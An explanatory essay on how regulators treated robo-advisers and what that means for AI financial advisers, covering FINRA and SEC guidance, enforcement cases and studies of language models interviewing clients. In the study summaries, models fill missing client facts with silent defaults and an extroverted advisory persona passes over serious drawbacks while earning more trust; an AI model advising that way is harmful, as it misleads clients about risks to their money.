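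A robo-adviser's program converts the client's questionnaire answers into a risk score and uses it to assign the client one of a few ready-made portfolios. FINRA reviewed several of these services in 2015 for its *Report on Digital Investment Advice*, which is reprinted in full in *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017), a collection of official documents from the law firm Morgan Lewis. The services asked between four and twelve questions, and most firms sorted clients into five to eight profiles. One service asked whether the client had ever lost 20% or more of their investments in a year and, if so, whether they had then sold, done nothing or bought more.

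Robo-advisers' portfolios mostly hold exchange-traded funds that track broad market indexes. According to *Are Robots Good Fiduciaries?* (Ji, 2017), robo-advisers typically charge about 0.25% of the portfolio a year, compared with 1% to 3% for a human adviser.

A hypothetical robo-adviser rates each client out of ten for risk capacity and for risk willingness, and uses the lower rating as the risk score. It puts 10% of the portfolio in shares for each point and the rest in bonds. A 25-year-old client has $30,000 set aside for graduate school in three years. The short horizon gives a capacity rating of 2, but the client says they would buy more after a 20% fall, which gives a willingness rating of 8. The risk score is 2, so the portfolio holds 20% in shares. Averaging the two ratings would give a score of 5 and put half the money in shares. If shares then fell by 30% while bonds held their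 value, the client would lose $1,800 using the lower rating and $4,500 using the average.

FINRA found that some firms averaged a client's contradictory answers. It called this a poor practice because the client can end up with more risk than they can tolerate. Using the more cautious answer is safer, but FINRA prefers that firms resolve the contradiction with the client.

After the first purchase, the program keeps the portfolio near its target. Suppose it acts when the proportion in shares drifts more than three percentage points from the target. (One firm FINRA reviewed used a 3% trigger and checked it daily.) If the student's $6,000 of shares gains 20% and the bonds don't move, shares make up $7,200 of $31,200, or 23.1%. The program sells $960 of shares and buys bonds, which brings shares back to 20%.

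Many services also offer tax-loss harvesting. The program sells a fund that has fallen in value, so that the client can set the loss against taxable gains, and buys a similar fund. The tax authorities disallow the loss if the client buys a "substantially identical" security within 30 days before or after the sale (a wash sale).

Fixed rules make each service's advice consistent, but the rules differ between firms. The research firm Cerulli Associates gave seven services the same profile of an imaginary 27-year-old saving for retirement, and they recommended holding between 51% and 90% in shares.

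### The argument that software could not be a fiduciary

Melanie Fein, a lawyer who advises on banking, securities and trust law, made the best-known case against these services. Fein (2015), in *Robo-Advisors*, examined the customer agreements and brochures of three leading firms and concluded that the firms did not give personal advice, meet a high standard of care or act in the client's best interest. Fein wrote the paper for Federated Investors, a traditional fund manager with an obvious interest in the answer. That is a reason to check the argument, but the contracts Fein quotes are still evidence.

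The Massachusetts Securities Division, which supervises smaller advisers in that state, cited Fein in a policy statement of 1 April 2016. The division said that fully automated robo-advisers, as then structured, "may be inherently unable" to carry out a fiduciary's obligations. It emailed the statement to every adviser on its register, according to its *2016 Mid-Year Newsletter* (2016). ThinkAdvisor's *Massachusetts to Scrutinize Robo-Advisors on Fiduciary Duties* (2016) reported that the division would judge new applicants case by case.

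Fein's argument starts from the standard of care in the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model law for trustees that nearly every state has adopted in some form. A trustee must consider the beneficiary's other resources, taxes and need for cash, judge each investment as part of the whole portfolio, and make a reasonable effort to verify the facts. The robo-advisers did little of this. One had clients agree that its plan would ignore any assets held elsewhere unless it specifically asked about them.

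Ji replies that the Act covers private trusts. No court decision or SEC release has extended it to investment advisers, and Fein offers no basis for doing so. Trustees manage property for people who often have no say in the matter, and the law holds them to a stricter duty than advisers. Ji seems plainly right on this point, and it removes much of Fein's case.

The Massachusetts Securities Division made a similar argument without relying on trust law. A fiduciary must inquire into the client's circumstances at the outset and later on, and the division doubted that a brief questionnaire was enough. The typical service didn't ask about outside accounts, took every answer as true, and relied on the client to report changes. It couldn't detect that a user was a child, or an elderly person who no longer understood their finances. It also left clients to decide whether an automated service was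 appropriate for them.

Ji replies that fiduciary duties are flexible and depend on the relationship the parties have agreed to. The SEC routinely lets human advisers narrow their services if the terms are clear, and Ji argues that software should get the same latitude. This is a good reply to the claim that robo-advisers are "inherently unable" to meet the duties, but a weaker reply to the division's examples, because a firm that has agreed only to run a diversified portfolio still has to know whether the client needs the money next year. The division conceded in a footnote that nothing in the law stops an internet-based adviser from complying, and that human contact doesn't guarantee compliance either. Its real objection was therefore to the questionnaires of 2016, and a firm could meet it by asking better questions. This is one attraction of a system that can hold an open-ended conversation.

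One robo-adviser's contract made the client responsible for determining that the investments were in the client's best interests. Another required the client to indemnify the firm against a wide range of losses, except those arising from the firm's own breach of fiduciary duty. Fein reads such clauses as signs that the firms did not see themselves as bound to act in the client's best interest. That may be true, but an adviser can't contract out of the federal duty, so the clauses show only what the firms hoped to owe. Massachusetts drew the better conclusion from the same documents, which is that the core duty remains and a disclaimer doesn't cure a failure to perform it.

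Critics also said that clients need a human adviser in a crash to talk them out of selling everything. Betterment, one of the largest independent robo-advisers, gave them an example in June 2016. On the morning after Britain voted to leave the European Union, it suspended trading for about two and a half hours to protect clients from bad prices, and many clients did not know their orders were waiting. Betterment handled that badly. But many human advisers can't be reached by phone during a panic either, and the duty of care has never required them to be.

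Fein was on firmer ground about conflicts of interest. The firms earned money by using affiliated brokers, by accepting payment for sending orders to particular trading firms, and by putting clients into their own funds. One service held part of each portfolio as cash at an affiliated bank, which earned more when the cash portion was larger and the interest paid to clients was lower. The firm disclosed this and pointed to its investment methodology as mitigation, and Fein could not see how the methodology addressed the conflict. (Fein didn't name the firm, but a quoted clause mentions the "SIP Program", and SIP stands for Schwab Intelligent Portfolios.)

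ThinkAdvisor's *Are Robo-Advisors Really Better Fiduciaries Than RIAs?* (2016) quotes the industry's reply that an online service removes the conflicts of interest created by paying individual salespeople incentives. FINRA agreed, but pointed out that conflicts between the firm and the client can remain. Ji notes that a firm can program its existing conflicts into an algorithm, and argues that the SEC should worry less about the quality of robo-advice and adopt a stricter disclosure rule to make these conflicts much more visible.

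Lawyers never fully agreed on how the existing rules apply to robo-advisers. Klass and Perelman (2018), two lawyers at Morgan Lewis, describe how digital advisers fit within those rules, while Strzelczyk, in *Rise of the Machines*, holds that the rules don't properly address whether a robo-adviser meets the fiduciary standard. Fein's position shifted. In later work, quoted in Financial Planning's *Fiduciary fail?*, Fein granted that robo-advisers are fiduciaries in the sense that they are registered and owe a duty of loyalty, but denied that this guarantees advice in each customer's best interest. The retirement-plan advisers' association NAPA reports that Fein would let only firms that meet the prudent investor standard advertise "best interest fiduciary advice". By then Fein was proposing a higher standard for both human advisers and software, rather than arguing that software fails the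 existing one.

### How the regulators settled it

Massachusetts had little leverage over robo-advisers because its statement covered only advisers registered with the state, and it acknowledged that most of the popular robo-advisers were registered with the SEC. The Massachusetts Securities Division's *Policy Statements* page still lists the statement, along with a second one from July 2016 for human advisers who use an outside robo-adviser to do the investing. These advisers must name the service, tell clients if they could hire it directly, and explain what the adviser's own fee buys. An adviser whose recommendations come mostly from a language model might be uncomfortable explaining that fee.

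The national bodies assumed that firms could comply and told them what to watch, without spending long on whether software could be a fiduciary. In a 2016 report that created no new legal requirements, FINRA reminded brokers that an employee who uses a digital tool can't treat it as a substitute for knowing the security or the customer. It suggested that firms test a tool's output before launch and regularly afterwards, make someone responsible for supervising it, and be able to explain to regulators how it works. FINRA also asked whether the person should be investing at all or would do better to pay off debt, a question that many services skipped. One firm tried to find out by asking prospective clients for their monthly income after expenses.

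The SEC's staff followed in February 2017 with guidance for robo-advisers under the Investment Advisers Act. The guidance, which Morgan Lewis also reprints, makes suggestions in three areas.

- Disclosure. A firm should explain that an algorithm manages the account, what the algorithm assumes, and when people might override it. It should not let clients believe that it considers information it ignores, such as their other accounts.
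- Questionnaires. The questions should elicit enough to support suitable advice, and the system should flag answers that contradict each other. If the client picks a portfolio other than the recommended one, the firm should consider explaining why it thinks another fits better.
- Compliance programmes. A firm should consider written procedures for testing its code and monitoring it in use, for overseeing any outside developer, and for telling clients about changes that may materially affect their portfolios.

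That September, the SEC sent a robo-adviser an information request with 66 items. The examiners asked for the formula behind each client's risk rating, the changes to the code, a log of tests under stressed conditions, and the reports that flagged clients whose answers didn't match their portfolios. They also asked whether the platform used artificial intelligence or machine learning.

In November 2021, the SEC's Division of Examinations published its observations on firms that gave advice electronically. It had sent deficiency letters to nearly all the firms it examined. Some based their advice on very few facts about the client. Some did not test whether their platform's advice matched clients' objectives, or had no written procedures to ensure that the algorithm worked as intended. Many firms that had registered with the SEC under an exemption for internet advisers did not qualify for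 it.

That exemption dates from 2002 and lets an adviser that would otherwise be too small register with the SEC, instead of state by state, if it gives its advice through an interactive website. The SEC tightened the exemption in March 2024. A firm that relies on it must now keep a working website or app through which it advises more than one client on an ongoing basis. It may no longer advise anyone by other means, which the old rule allowed for up to 14 clients a year. Software must generate the advice using personal information that the client supplies through the site. Firms had until 31 March 2025 to comply.

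A conversational AI adviser seems to fit that description, so a start-up could probably register with the SEC from its first day. But because the software must generate the advice, a small firm that had a human adviser take over difficult conversations could lose the exemption. This gives small firms a reason to leave out a safeguard that clients might well want.

### The enforcement cases

The SEC brought its first two cases against robo-advisers on the same day in December 2018. Wealthfront, which managed more than $11 billion, had told clients in its tax-loss harvesting programme that it monitored their accounts for wash sales. For more than three years it did not, and wash sales occurred in at least 31% of the enrolled accounts. It had also republished client testimonials on social media, which the rules then prohibited, and paid bloggers for referrals without the required disclosures.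 The SEC found that Wealthfront had broken the Act's ban on misleading clients, on which the fiduciary duty rests, and the separate requirement to run an adequate compliance programme. Wealthfront paid a $250,000 penalty.

Hedgeable, a far smaller firm with about $81 million under management, published comparisons between its clients' returns and those of two competitors. It calculated its own figure from fewer than 4% of its client accounts, which had done better than average, and didn't base the competitors' figures on their actual trading models. Hedgeable paid $80,000 for misleading advertising and for compliance and record-keeping failures.

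The Schwab case, in June 2022, was much larger and concerned the cash holdings that Fein had pointed to seven years earlier. Schwab Intelligent Portfolios charged no advisory fee, and from 2015 to 2018 Schwab told clients that a disciplined methodology determined how much of each portfolio to hold in cash. According to the SEC, Schwab set the cash level to bring in a minimum amount of revenue. Its affiliated bank lent the money out and kept the difference between what it earned and what it paid clients. Schwab's own analysis showed that under most market conditions the cash would leave clients with lower returns for the same risk. Three Schwab companies agreed to pay $187 million, including a $135 million penalty and about $52 million in profits and interest, without admitting or denying the findings.

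Schwab breached its duty of loyalty. It had disclosed that a conflict of interest might exist, but not that the conflict determined how much cash clients held, so clients' consent to a possible conflict did not cover this. The preset rules presumably worked as designed, with the firm's interest as one of the inputs.

In April 2023, Betterment agreed to pay $9 million to settle SEC charges over its tax-loss harvesting service. It had said that it scanned accounts daily for losses to harvest, even after it switched to scanning every other day. Coding errors had also stopped it from harvesting any losses for some clients. The errors look like failures of care, but the SEC mainly faulted Betterment for misleading clients about the service and failing to maintain adequate compliance procedures.

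None of these four cases rested on a finding that a questionnaire was too short or that a client got the wrong portfolio. That fits Ji's view that conflicts were the real danger, but it doesn't prove that the recommendations were good. It is much easier to prove that a statement on a website is false than that a portfolio of index funds is unsuitable, and the examiners' letters show that they had doubts about the quality of the advice.

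### What carries over to language models

Much of this applies to language models unchanged. The firm still has to describe its system truthfully, which is harder when it doesn't fully understand the system. A developer's update to the underlying model can matter as much as a change to a robo-adviser's code, and the SEC staff's suggestions about testing changes and overseeing outside suppliers apply to such updates with little adjustment.

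Robo-advisers and conversational advisers differ in how fully they can be tested. A robo-adviser questionnaire with seven questions and four possible answers to each allows 4⁷ = 16,384 sets of answers. A firm can run every set through its program and check the result. Because the rules are fixed, the firm then knows what each future client will get until somebody changes the code. There are also only a handful of portfolios, so a committee can consider each one in detail.

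With a conversational adviser, whose inputs are unlimited and whose answers vary, the firm can only take samples. Unless the firm restricts it, the system may also discuss thousands of securities. If the firm runs *n* independent test conversations and finds no unsuitable recommendation, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/*n*. So 3,000 clean tests support a claim of less than one failure in a thousand, which over a million conversations could still mean almost a thousand people with unsuitable advice. Even that assumes that real clients talk like the ones in the tests. (A firm can recover some of the old certainty by letting the model do the talking while fixed rules choose the portfolio.)

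SEC examiners found robo-adviser firms that hadn't checked their programs, even though those programs were about as easy to check as financial software gets. Wealthfront advertised a check that it wasn't performing. If firms neglected testing when it was cheap and could be nearly complete, there is little reason to expect them to test conversational AI advisers voluntarily, when testing is expensive and can't come close to covering everything.

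The examiners' 2017 request would also need rewriting for firms that use language models. A robo-adviser could probably have supplied its risk formula on a page or two, but an examiner given a language model's billions of numerical parameters would learn almost nothing about the advice the next client will get.

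## Whether a conversation can establish what an adviser must know

Massachusetts objected in 2016 that robo-advisers asked their clients too little. Typical forms are short, such as the questionnaire from Schwab's website that *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) uses, which has two questions about time horizon and five about risk tolerance. A client could answer all seven without mentioning a credit-card debt, a tax bill or an account at another firm. In a conversation, the client can bring these up or the system can ask about them. But a conversation may not cover the same questions with every client, as a form does, so a client can leave satisfied without anyone having mentioned the debt.

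### The investor profile, item by item

| Item | How a conversational adviser could get it | How to check it | What makes it out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Account record, or one question | Identity documents | Only the passing of time |
| Other investments | A list from the client, or linked accounts | Statements | Any trade at another firm |
| Financial situation | Questions on income, assets, debts, regular bills and dependants | Bank records | Job loss, divorce, illness |
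| Tax status | Type of account, tax bracket, country of residence | Tax forms | A new tax year, a move abroad |
| Objectives | What the money is for, and which goal comes first | Compare with the dates and sums the client gives | A change of plan |
| Experience | What the client has owned, and through which falls | Trading history; ask the client to explain the product | Changes slowly |
| Time horizon | A date for each goal | Compare with age and objectives | Shortens every year |
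| Need for cash | Amount and date of each planned withdrawal | Mostly uncheckable | Each withdrawal, each surprise |
| Risk tolerance | Reaction to a loss stated in dollars | Ask again later and compare | Can shift for no visible reason |
| Risk capacity | Work it out from the other items | Redo the calculation | A change in any of them |

A firm can check most of the financial facts against records, but usually only the client knows what the money is for, when they will need it and how they feel about losses.

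FINRA says that asking clients for information ordinarily counts as reasonable diligence by an American broker, who may generally rely on the answers unless there are "red flags", such as confusing questions or clear signs of diminished capacity. The FCA requires more of British firms, which must take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is reliable. These include telling clients why accuracy matters, using questions they are likely to understand, and looking for obvious inaccuracies. Unlike a form, a chat assistant can rephrase a question that the client didn't understand. But a firm can test a form's wording on real clients before launch, whereas a model may word its questions differently every time.

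For American brokers, the profile also includes anything else the customer discloses, which can be a lot in a long chat. A remark made forty messages earlier about a parent's care-home fees may belong in the profile as much as the customer's age.

### Willingness, capacity and behaviour

Only the client can say how much loss they are willing to bear, but their risk capacity, the loss they can financially absorb, is closer to a calculation. An adviser who asks "how much could you afford to lose?" will get a guess, and should instead ask about the client's income and debts, and when they will need the money.

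Willingness is hard to measure too, because people answer the same question differently at different times. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, used a US survey that asked 3,712 people the same four-option question about risk in 2007 and again in 2009, when 41% chose a different answer. The researchers then described 800 of the households to seven current models and asked what share of each household's financial assets to put in stocks, changing only the risk answer. Where the answer had changed, the recommended share moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

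Advice should change somewhat when a client's answer changes. To estimate how much, Bakshi and colleagues treat each answer as a true attitude plus noise. If *x* is the answer and *m* is the attitude that the client's other facts would predict, the best estimate of the true attitude is *m* + λ(*x* − *m*), where λ = (ρ − *R*²)/(1 − *R*²). Here ρ is the correlation between the two rounds of answers (0.47), and *R*² is the share of the variation in answers that the other facts explain (0.21). λ is therefore about 0.33, so an answer one step bolder should raise the estimate by a third of a step. By this standard, the models moved their advice 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as they should have. This result depends on strong assumptions, including that the changes in answers were noise, but a financial crisis fell between the two rounds and may have changed clients' true attitudes. If the answers were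 much more reliable, with ρ at 0.8, six of the models would still move their advice too far, by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5.

Telling the models that clients' answers were unreliable made most models' recommendations more consistent. But it also raised the average stock allocation from 4% to 22% for clients who had said they would take no risk at all. If they meant what they said, the warning led the models to recommend more risk than the clients wanted.

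Perhaps, then, an adviser should watch what clients do. Economists distinguish stated preference, which is what people say they want, from revealed preference, which is what their choices imply. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Conv-FinRe*, had ten people pick stocks in a 30-day simulation. For each person they estimated two numbers, *a* and *b*, that best explained the picks on the assumption that people prefer stocks with a high value of

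average return − *a* × variance − *b* × largest fall.

The participants rated plain-language summaries of their own estimates 7.8 out of 9 for accuracy. Yet language models that ranked stocks well by this formula often failed to match the participants' choices. The simulation had only ten participants, and a month of stock picks can't show when someone plans to retire. Behaviour is also ambiguous. A client who sold everything in the last crash may have panicked or needed the cash, and the adviser has to ask which.

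### What clients leave out

Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked US adults to write the messages they would send to a language model for help with spending and investing, and kept responses from 952 people. They told participants to assume the model knew nothing about them and to include whatever would help. Participants' descriptions of their finances averaged 43 words. Only 34% of the descriptions gave any dollar amount, and only 6% of respondents explicitly mentioned liquidity (ready access to cash).

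GPT-5.2 brought up liquidity in 84% of its replies, usually by recommending an emergency fund. So the model had the right topic, but a standard paragraph on emergency funds doesn't establish that this person needs a particular sum by a particular date. A fuller prompt, with the person's finances set out and an instruction to act as a professional adviser, made the spending advice smoother and less reliant on rules of thumb. (It changed the facts and the instructions together, so the improvement isn't all due to the facts.)

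What people choose to write also affects the advice they get. The model recommended more in diversified stock funds to men than to women. Choukhmane and colleagues trace about two-thirds of this gap to differences in what men and women wrote. The rest appeared when the researchers attached different gender labels to the same messages.

When a fact about the client is missing, a model can assume a default and give a fluent answer that doesn't reveal the assumption. Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026), in *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, gave models the case of an Indian investor who lives abroad and is selling a bond fund. The fund company must withhold tax from such an investor, which here reduces the payout by about 16,500 rupees. When the researchers removed the investor's residency from the profile, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the figure for someone living in India in all 20 runs and never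 mentioned that the residency was missing. They had picked that model because it failed in early trials, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is. When the residency was on file, the newer GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash looked it up without prompting and calculated correctly every time.

A silent default like this is a legal as well as a practical problem. If a broker may not assume information that a customer has declined to give, it can hardly do so when its system never prompted the customer for that information.

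A model may also fail to use the facts it has. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, gave OpenAI models 1,000 invented client profiles and worked out which facts best predicted the portfolios the models recommended. For most models, stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight, and age and time horizon accounted for far less. For GPT-5.4, the strongest model they tested, the weight was spread more evenly across the facts.

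### The Takayanagi study

In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) tested the whole sequence on people, from interview to advice to decision. They recruited 64 participants at a university and analysed results from 60. Each participant read a story of 150 to 200 words about an investor, then played that investor instead of discussing their own money. Each story implied three preferences without listing them. One investor wanted fast-growing healthcare companies, and another wanted steady dividends from established firms. The third was a risk-taker who looked for undervalued shares in cyclical industries, which rise and fall with the economy.

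The adviser was Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model. It interviewed each participant until it judged that it had covered the target preferences, which typically took about five minutes. The participant then discussed four companies with it, one at a time, and ranked the companies by how much they wanted to invest in each. The researchers compared each ranking with one based on a financial expert's scores. In one group, 29 people tried an adviser that had the results of the interview and one that didn't. In the other, 31 people tried two personalised advisers, one with an extroverted and agreeable persona and the other with a conscientious and reserved one.

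In the interviews, the model captured 70% of the preferences on average, where guessing would get 50%. A human expert with the same instructions captured 85%. The model matched the expert on the growth investor (78% each) and came close on the dividend investor (82% against 89%), but fell far behind on the risk-taker (53% against 89%). The expert interviewed only three people per investor, so the expert's score for each investor is based on nine preferences, and one more mistake would have lowered it by 11 points.

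Participants and the model both contributed to the failures. Some participants confused growth shares with undervalued ones, or didn't know which industries are cyclical. The model sometimes recorded preferences that the participant hadn't expressed, more often when the participant was unsure or gave contradictory answers. For example, an investor might ask for non-cyclical companies and also for consumer discretionary ones, which are cyclical because they sell things people can put off buying. A good interviewer would ask what the investor meant. Takayanagi and colleagues suggest building in a check for such contradictions.

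The next table shows how closely the participants' rankings agreed with the expert's, on a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order). An interview counted as successful if the model captured more than half of the preferences.

| Adviser | All sessions | After a successful interview | After a failed interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not personalised | 0.11 | – | – |
| Personalised | 0.31 | 0.48 | −0.23 |
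| Personalised, extroverted | 0.12 | 0.24 | −0.29 |
| Personalised, conscientious | 0.26 | 0.37 | −0.03 |

Personalisation produced a statistically significant improvement only when the interview succeeded. After a failed interview, participants' rankings tended to go against the expert's, and Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that a misinformed adviser steers people towards the wrong shares. That is plausible, but participants may instead have misread the story, which would have led them both to give the model wrong answers and to rank the companies badly even without its help.

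The participants could hardly tell the advisers apart. They rated the personalised one higher for the information it provided, but not significantly higher for trust or overall satisfaction. They were more willing to use the extroverted adviser again than the one with the other persona (5.5 out of 7, against 4.9). Where both interviews had succeeded, they also felt more emotional trust in the extroverted adviser (5.2 against 4.7), even though their rankings were worse with it. The extroverted adviser used more positive language and tended to pass over serious drawbacks.

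The evidence that the personas differed in advice quality is weaker than the evidence that they differed in ratings, because when about thirty people rank four companies each, chance alone could easily produce averages of 0.12 and 0.26. It is safer to conclude that participants' ratings did not reveal bad advice, so a firm can't use client satisfaction as evidence that its assistant has understood its clients.

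The study covers only part of an investor profile. The three preferences were about types of share, and the accuracy score didn't cover debts, income or the need for cash. Much stronger models are now available and may invent fewer preferences, but some clients will still confuse growth and value shares.

### Choosing the next question

FINRA wants firms to clear up contradictions with the client, and Bakshi and colleagues tested how one such question changes the advice. For 200 of their households, they made today's risk answer differ by one step from the previous one. When the models gave advice without asking about the difference, they followed today's answer, and the recommended share in stocks moved by 33.5 points on average. When the adviser asked first and the client replied that today's answer was a mistake, the share moved by 1.9 points. When the client instead confirmed the change,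 the models responded to it in full.

The researchers wrote both the question and the replies, and the replies were unambiguous. So the test shows that current models can use a clear correction, but not that they would detect when to ask for one. Real clients also give vague answers, such as "somewhere in between, I suppose", which the test did not include.

Asking too many questions also causes problems. Yadav and colleagues told a small open model to check that its data matched the question before answering. Wrong answers fell from 38 to 9 out of 53, but fully correct answers fell from 11 to none because the model replied with a question 33 times. It also asked a question in 21 of 53 cases where the data gave it no reason to ask. Unnecessary questions may lead clients to give up or answer carelessly.

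*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that calculates which question to ask a client. It keeps 200 weighted guesses about what the client cares about, and each guess ranks the available portfolios. The system measures its uncertainty as the entropy −Σ *P*(σ) log *P*(σ), where *P*(σ) is the total weight of the guesses that produce the ranking σ. If two rankings each have half the weight, the entropy is log 2, and an answer that rules out one of them reduces it to zero. The system scores candidate questions mainly by the expected reduction in entropy, and a language model writes out the highest-scoring one. Clients can also state hard rules, which disqualify any portfolio that breaks them. If a highly ranked portfolio conflicts with a rule, the system can ask the client about the conflict.

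In tests on simulated investors, this method produced better early recommendations than language models working alone, though mixing several types of question made the later results less stable. Simulated investors don't misunderstand questions or change their minds, so the method still needs a trial with people. But it seems right that a question is worth asking if the plausible answers would lead to different recommendations. This principle also fits FINRA's rule, which lets a firm skip an item of the profile if it documents why the item is irrelevant.

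### A client who asks for aggressive growth

Suppose a customer in the United States tells a broker's AI assistant, "I'm 61, I've saved $240,000 and I want aggressive growth." The model might fill in the missing details with defaults, such as retirement in the late sixties and decades of investing after that, and recommend mostly shares.

The assistant should first ask whether the client will need any of the money soon. The client says they need $60,000 within two years. The assistant then needs to ask whether the date is fixed, as with a signed contract, or the spending could be postponed until a bad market recovers. It also needs to ask whether the client has other money to pay for it, and whether the $240,000 in savings is before or after tax. If the savings were in an account where every withdrawal was taxed at 22%, the client would have to withdraw almost $77,000 to spend $60,000. The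 client replies that the date is fixed, that there is no other money, and that the savings are after tax.

Next the assistant asks how much money must remain, and the client wants at least $140,000 left for retirement after the $60,000 is gone. The assistant should find out when retirement starts, what Social Security or a pension will pay, and whether the client needs the full $140,000 or just picked a round number. If the client does need it, they can afford to lose $40,000, a sixth of their savings.

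That conflicts with "aggressive growth" for the whole sum, so the assistant should put both statements to the client and ask what they meant. Averaging the two would be the mistake that FINRA criticised in robo-advisers, and ignoring either would be no better. Perhaps the client wanted growth only for the money they could spare. Perhaps they fear that $140,000 won't be enough, in which case they need advice on retirement income, and working longer may help more than taking risk. If they are willing to end up with less than $140,000 after all, the assistant should ask what they would live on and record that the minimum has changed.

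An AI adviser should also ask about the client's debts, dependants and experience of losses, and ask what the client would do if $240,000 became $170,000 within a year. A loss in dollars is easier to imagine than a risk label like "aggressive".

The assistant should decline to recommend anything if the client won't say when the $60,000 is due or whether other money could cover it. Even an American broker, who may sometimes go ahead without an answer, can't do so here, because the answer determines how much the client can afford to lose. If the client merely prefers not to name their employer, the assistant can carry on. It should also stop if the client seems not to understand the questions, or if somebody else appears to be dictating the replies.

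If the client insists on the $60,000, the $140,000 and aggressive growth for everything, the assistant should refuse to recommend the aggressive portfolio and explain why. Whether a model would keep refusing under pressure is a separate problem. The client may still be able to place the trades without advice, in which case British guidance says the firm should get written confirmation of the instructions.

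### Later sessions and vulnerable clients

A language model retains nothing from one session to the next unless the service stores it and supplies it again. If the 61-year-old returns in a year and the assistant no longer has the earlier conversation, it may recommend a fund without accounting for the $60,000. Even with that conversation, it may set aside $60,000 that the client has already spent unless it asks what has changed. British firms that have a continuing relationship with a client must have procedures for keeping the client's information up to date, so a stored profile needs a date for each fact, and the assistant should confirm the important ones before relying on them.

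An assistant can also apply stored facts to the wrong account or person. FINRA allows a customer to have different profiles for different accounts, such as a cautious one for a child's education and an aggressive one for spare money. But a firm may not use facts from one account to justify a recommendation that would be wrong for another. An assistant with a single memory for everything could easily do that, and it may treat a couple who share a login as one client.

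Vulnerable clients are harder to recognise in text. A human adviser may hear confusion in a client's voice or see a relative answering for them. A transcript still offers clues, such as repeated questions, a sudden change of vocabulary, or an urgent wish to withdraw everything. Software could search every conversation for these clues, but there is little evidence on how well this would work. Takayanagi and colleagues recruited adults who were fluent in English and interested in investing, and Bakshi and colleagues left out households with less than $5,000 in financial assets. Mills may be right that well-designed systems could radically improve outcomes for people who need more support, but these studies mostly tested the people who need it least.

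### What linked accounts can and can't show

If a client lets the assistant read their bank, brokerage and pension accounts, it can skip most questions about income, balances, debts and regular bills. Mills points out that AI, unlike online search, can combine a consumer's own data with wider knowledge. Linked accounts would supply many of the dollar amounts that most people in the Choukhmane survey left out. Account data is also more accurate than memory and updates automatically.

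Links cover only the accounts that the client connects, though, so an adviser may not notice that a spouse's pension, a house or a private loan is missing. FINRA lets a broker judge a recommendation against the customer's whole portfolio only if the broker knows what is in it and the customer agrees to that approach. Account data also shows payments but not the reasons for them, so a monthly transfer to a brother could be a gift, a debt or rent. The model may also fail to use what it retrieves. In one of Yadav and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro fetched the investor's residency in all 15 runs but still repeated a figure meant for residents in 14 of them.

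Linking accounts also makes it harder for a firm to claim ignorance of a client's finances. The British test considers what a firm ought to know, so a firm will struggle to defend a recommendation based on a client's salary if its own data feed shows that the salary stopped in March.

Linked accounts would confirm the 61-year-old's $240,000 within seconds. They wouldn't show the $60,000, which the client hasn't spent yet, or the $140,000, which reflects a decision about retirement. Without those two figures, the assistant can't work out that the client can afford to lose only $40,000.

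## Whether the recommendations fit the client

The assistant's interview establishes that the 61-year-old needs $60,000 within two years and at least $140,000 after that. The assistant can still recommend the wrong investments, because a model can summarise a client's plans accurately and then suggest much the same portfolio it suggests to everyone else.

### The three parts of suitability

American brokers must meet three conditions for a recommendation to count as suitable. One is that they have a reasonable basis for thinking the product suits at least some investors, which includes understanding its risks and rewards. A broker who recommends a fund without understanding it breaks the rule even if the fund does well. The firm still needs that understanding when a language model writes the recommendation, but a firm whose assistant will discuss thousands of securities has probably studied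 only a few of them. Recommending a savings account that the model made up also fails this condition, because a product that doesn't exist can't suit any investor.

The recommendation must also fit the particular customer. A fund that doubles each day's movement in a share index may suit a professional trader who watches it hourly, but it won't suit someone who needs the money for a house in two years. Most research on AI advice is about this kind of fit.

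Finally, a series of recommended trades must not be excessive. FINRA looks at the turnover rate (how many times a year the account replaces its holdings) and the cost-to-equity ratio (the return the account must earn to cover its costs). Turnover above six or a cost-to-equity ratio above 20% usually indicates excessive trading. If a $50,000 account pays $12,000 a year in commissions and other costs, its investments have to earn 24% before the customer makes any money. Until 2020 this requirement applied only to brokers who controlled the customer's account. It now applies regardless of control, so a firm can't defend its assistant by arguing that the customer approved every trade.

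Regulation Best Interest also requires brokers to compare costs and reasonably available alternatives. Suppose two funds follow the same index, but one charges 0.05% a year and the other 0.85%. Both may be suitable, but on $90,000 the more expensive one costs an extra $720 a year, and a broker who recommends it needs a reason. The rule doesn't require brokers to recommend the cheapest product, but an assistant that names whichever fund appears most often in its training data hasn't made either comparison. British and EU firms must make a similar comparison as part of assessing suitability, and when they advise a client to switch investments, they must be able to show that the benefits exceed the costs.

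None of these conditions depends on how the investment performs, because regulators don't judge a recommendation in hindsight. Suitable and unsuitable recommendations can both make or lose money, so a test that ranks AI advisers by their returns doesn't measure suitability.

### Two portfolios for the 61-year-old

Suppose shares fall by 35% before the client needs the $60,000, while cash and bonds keep their value. A portfolio with 90% in shares, which is one reading of "aggressive growth", starts with $216,000 in shares and $24,000 in bonds. After the fall, the shares are worth $140,400 and the whole portfolio is worth $164,400. The client spends the $60,000 and has $104,400 left, which is $35,600 below the $140,000 floor.

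Now suppose the assistant sets aside the $60,000 in cash and puts half of the remaining $180,000 in shares. The fall reduces the $90,000 in shares to $58,500. After the client pays for the planned spending from the cash, $148,500 is left, so only this portfolio meets the floor.

| Change in share prices | Left after spending $60,000, with 90% in shares | Left after spending $60,000, with cash set aside and half the rest in shares |
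|---|---|---|
| Rise of 20% | $223,200 | $198,000 |
| Fall of 35% | $104,400 | $148,500 |
| Fall of 55% | $61,200 | $130,500 |

If shares rise by 20%, the unsuitable portfolio leaves the client $25,200 better off than the suitable one. The recommendation would still have been wrong, even though the client would presumably be happy with the result.

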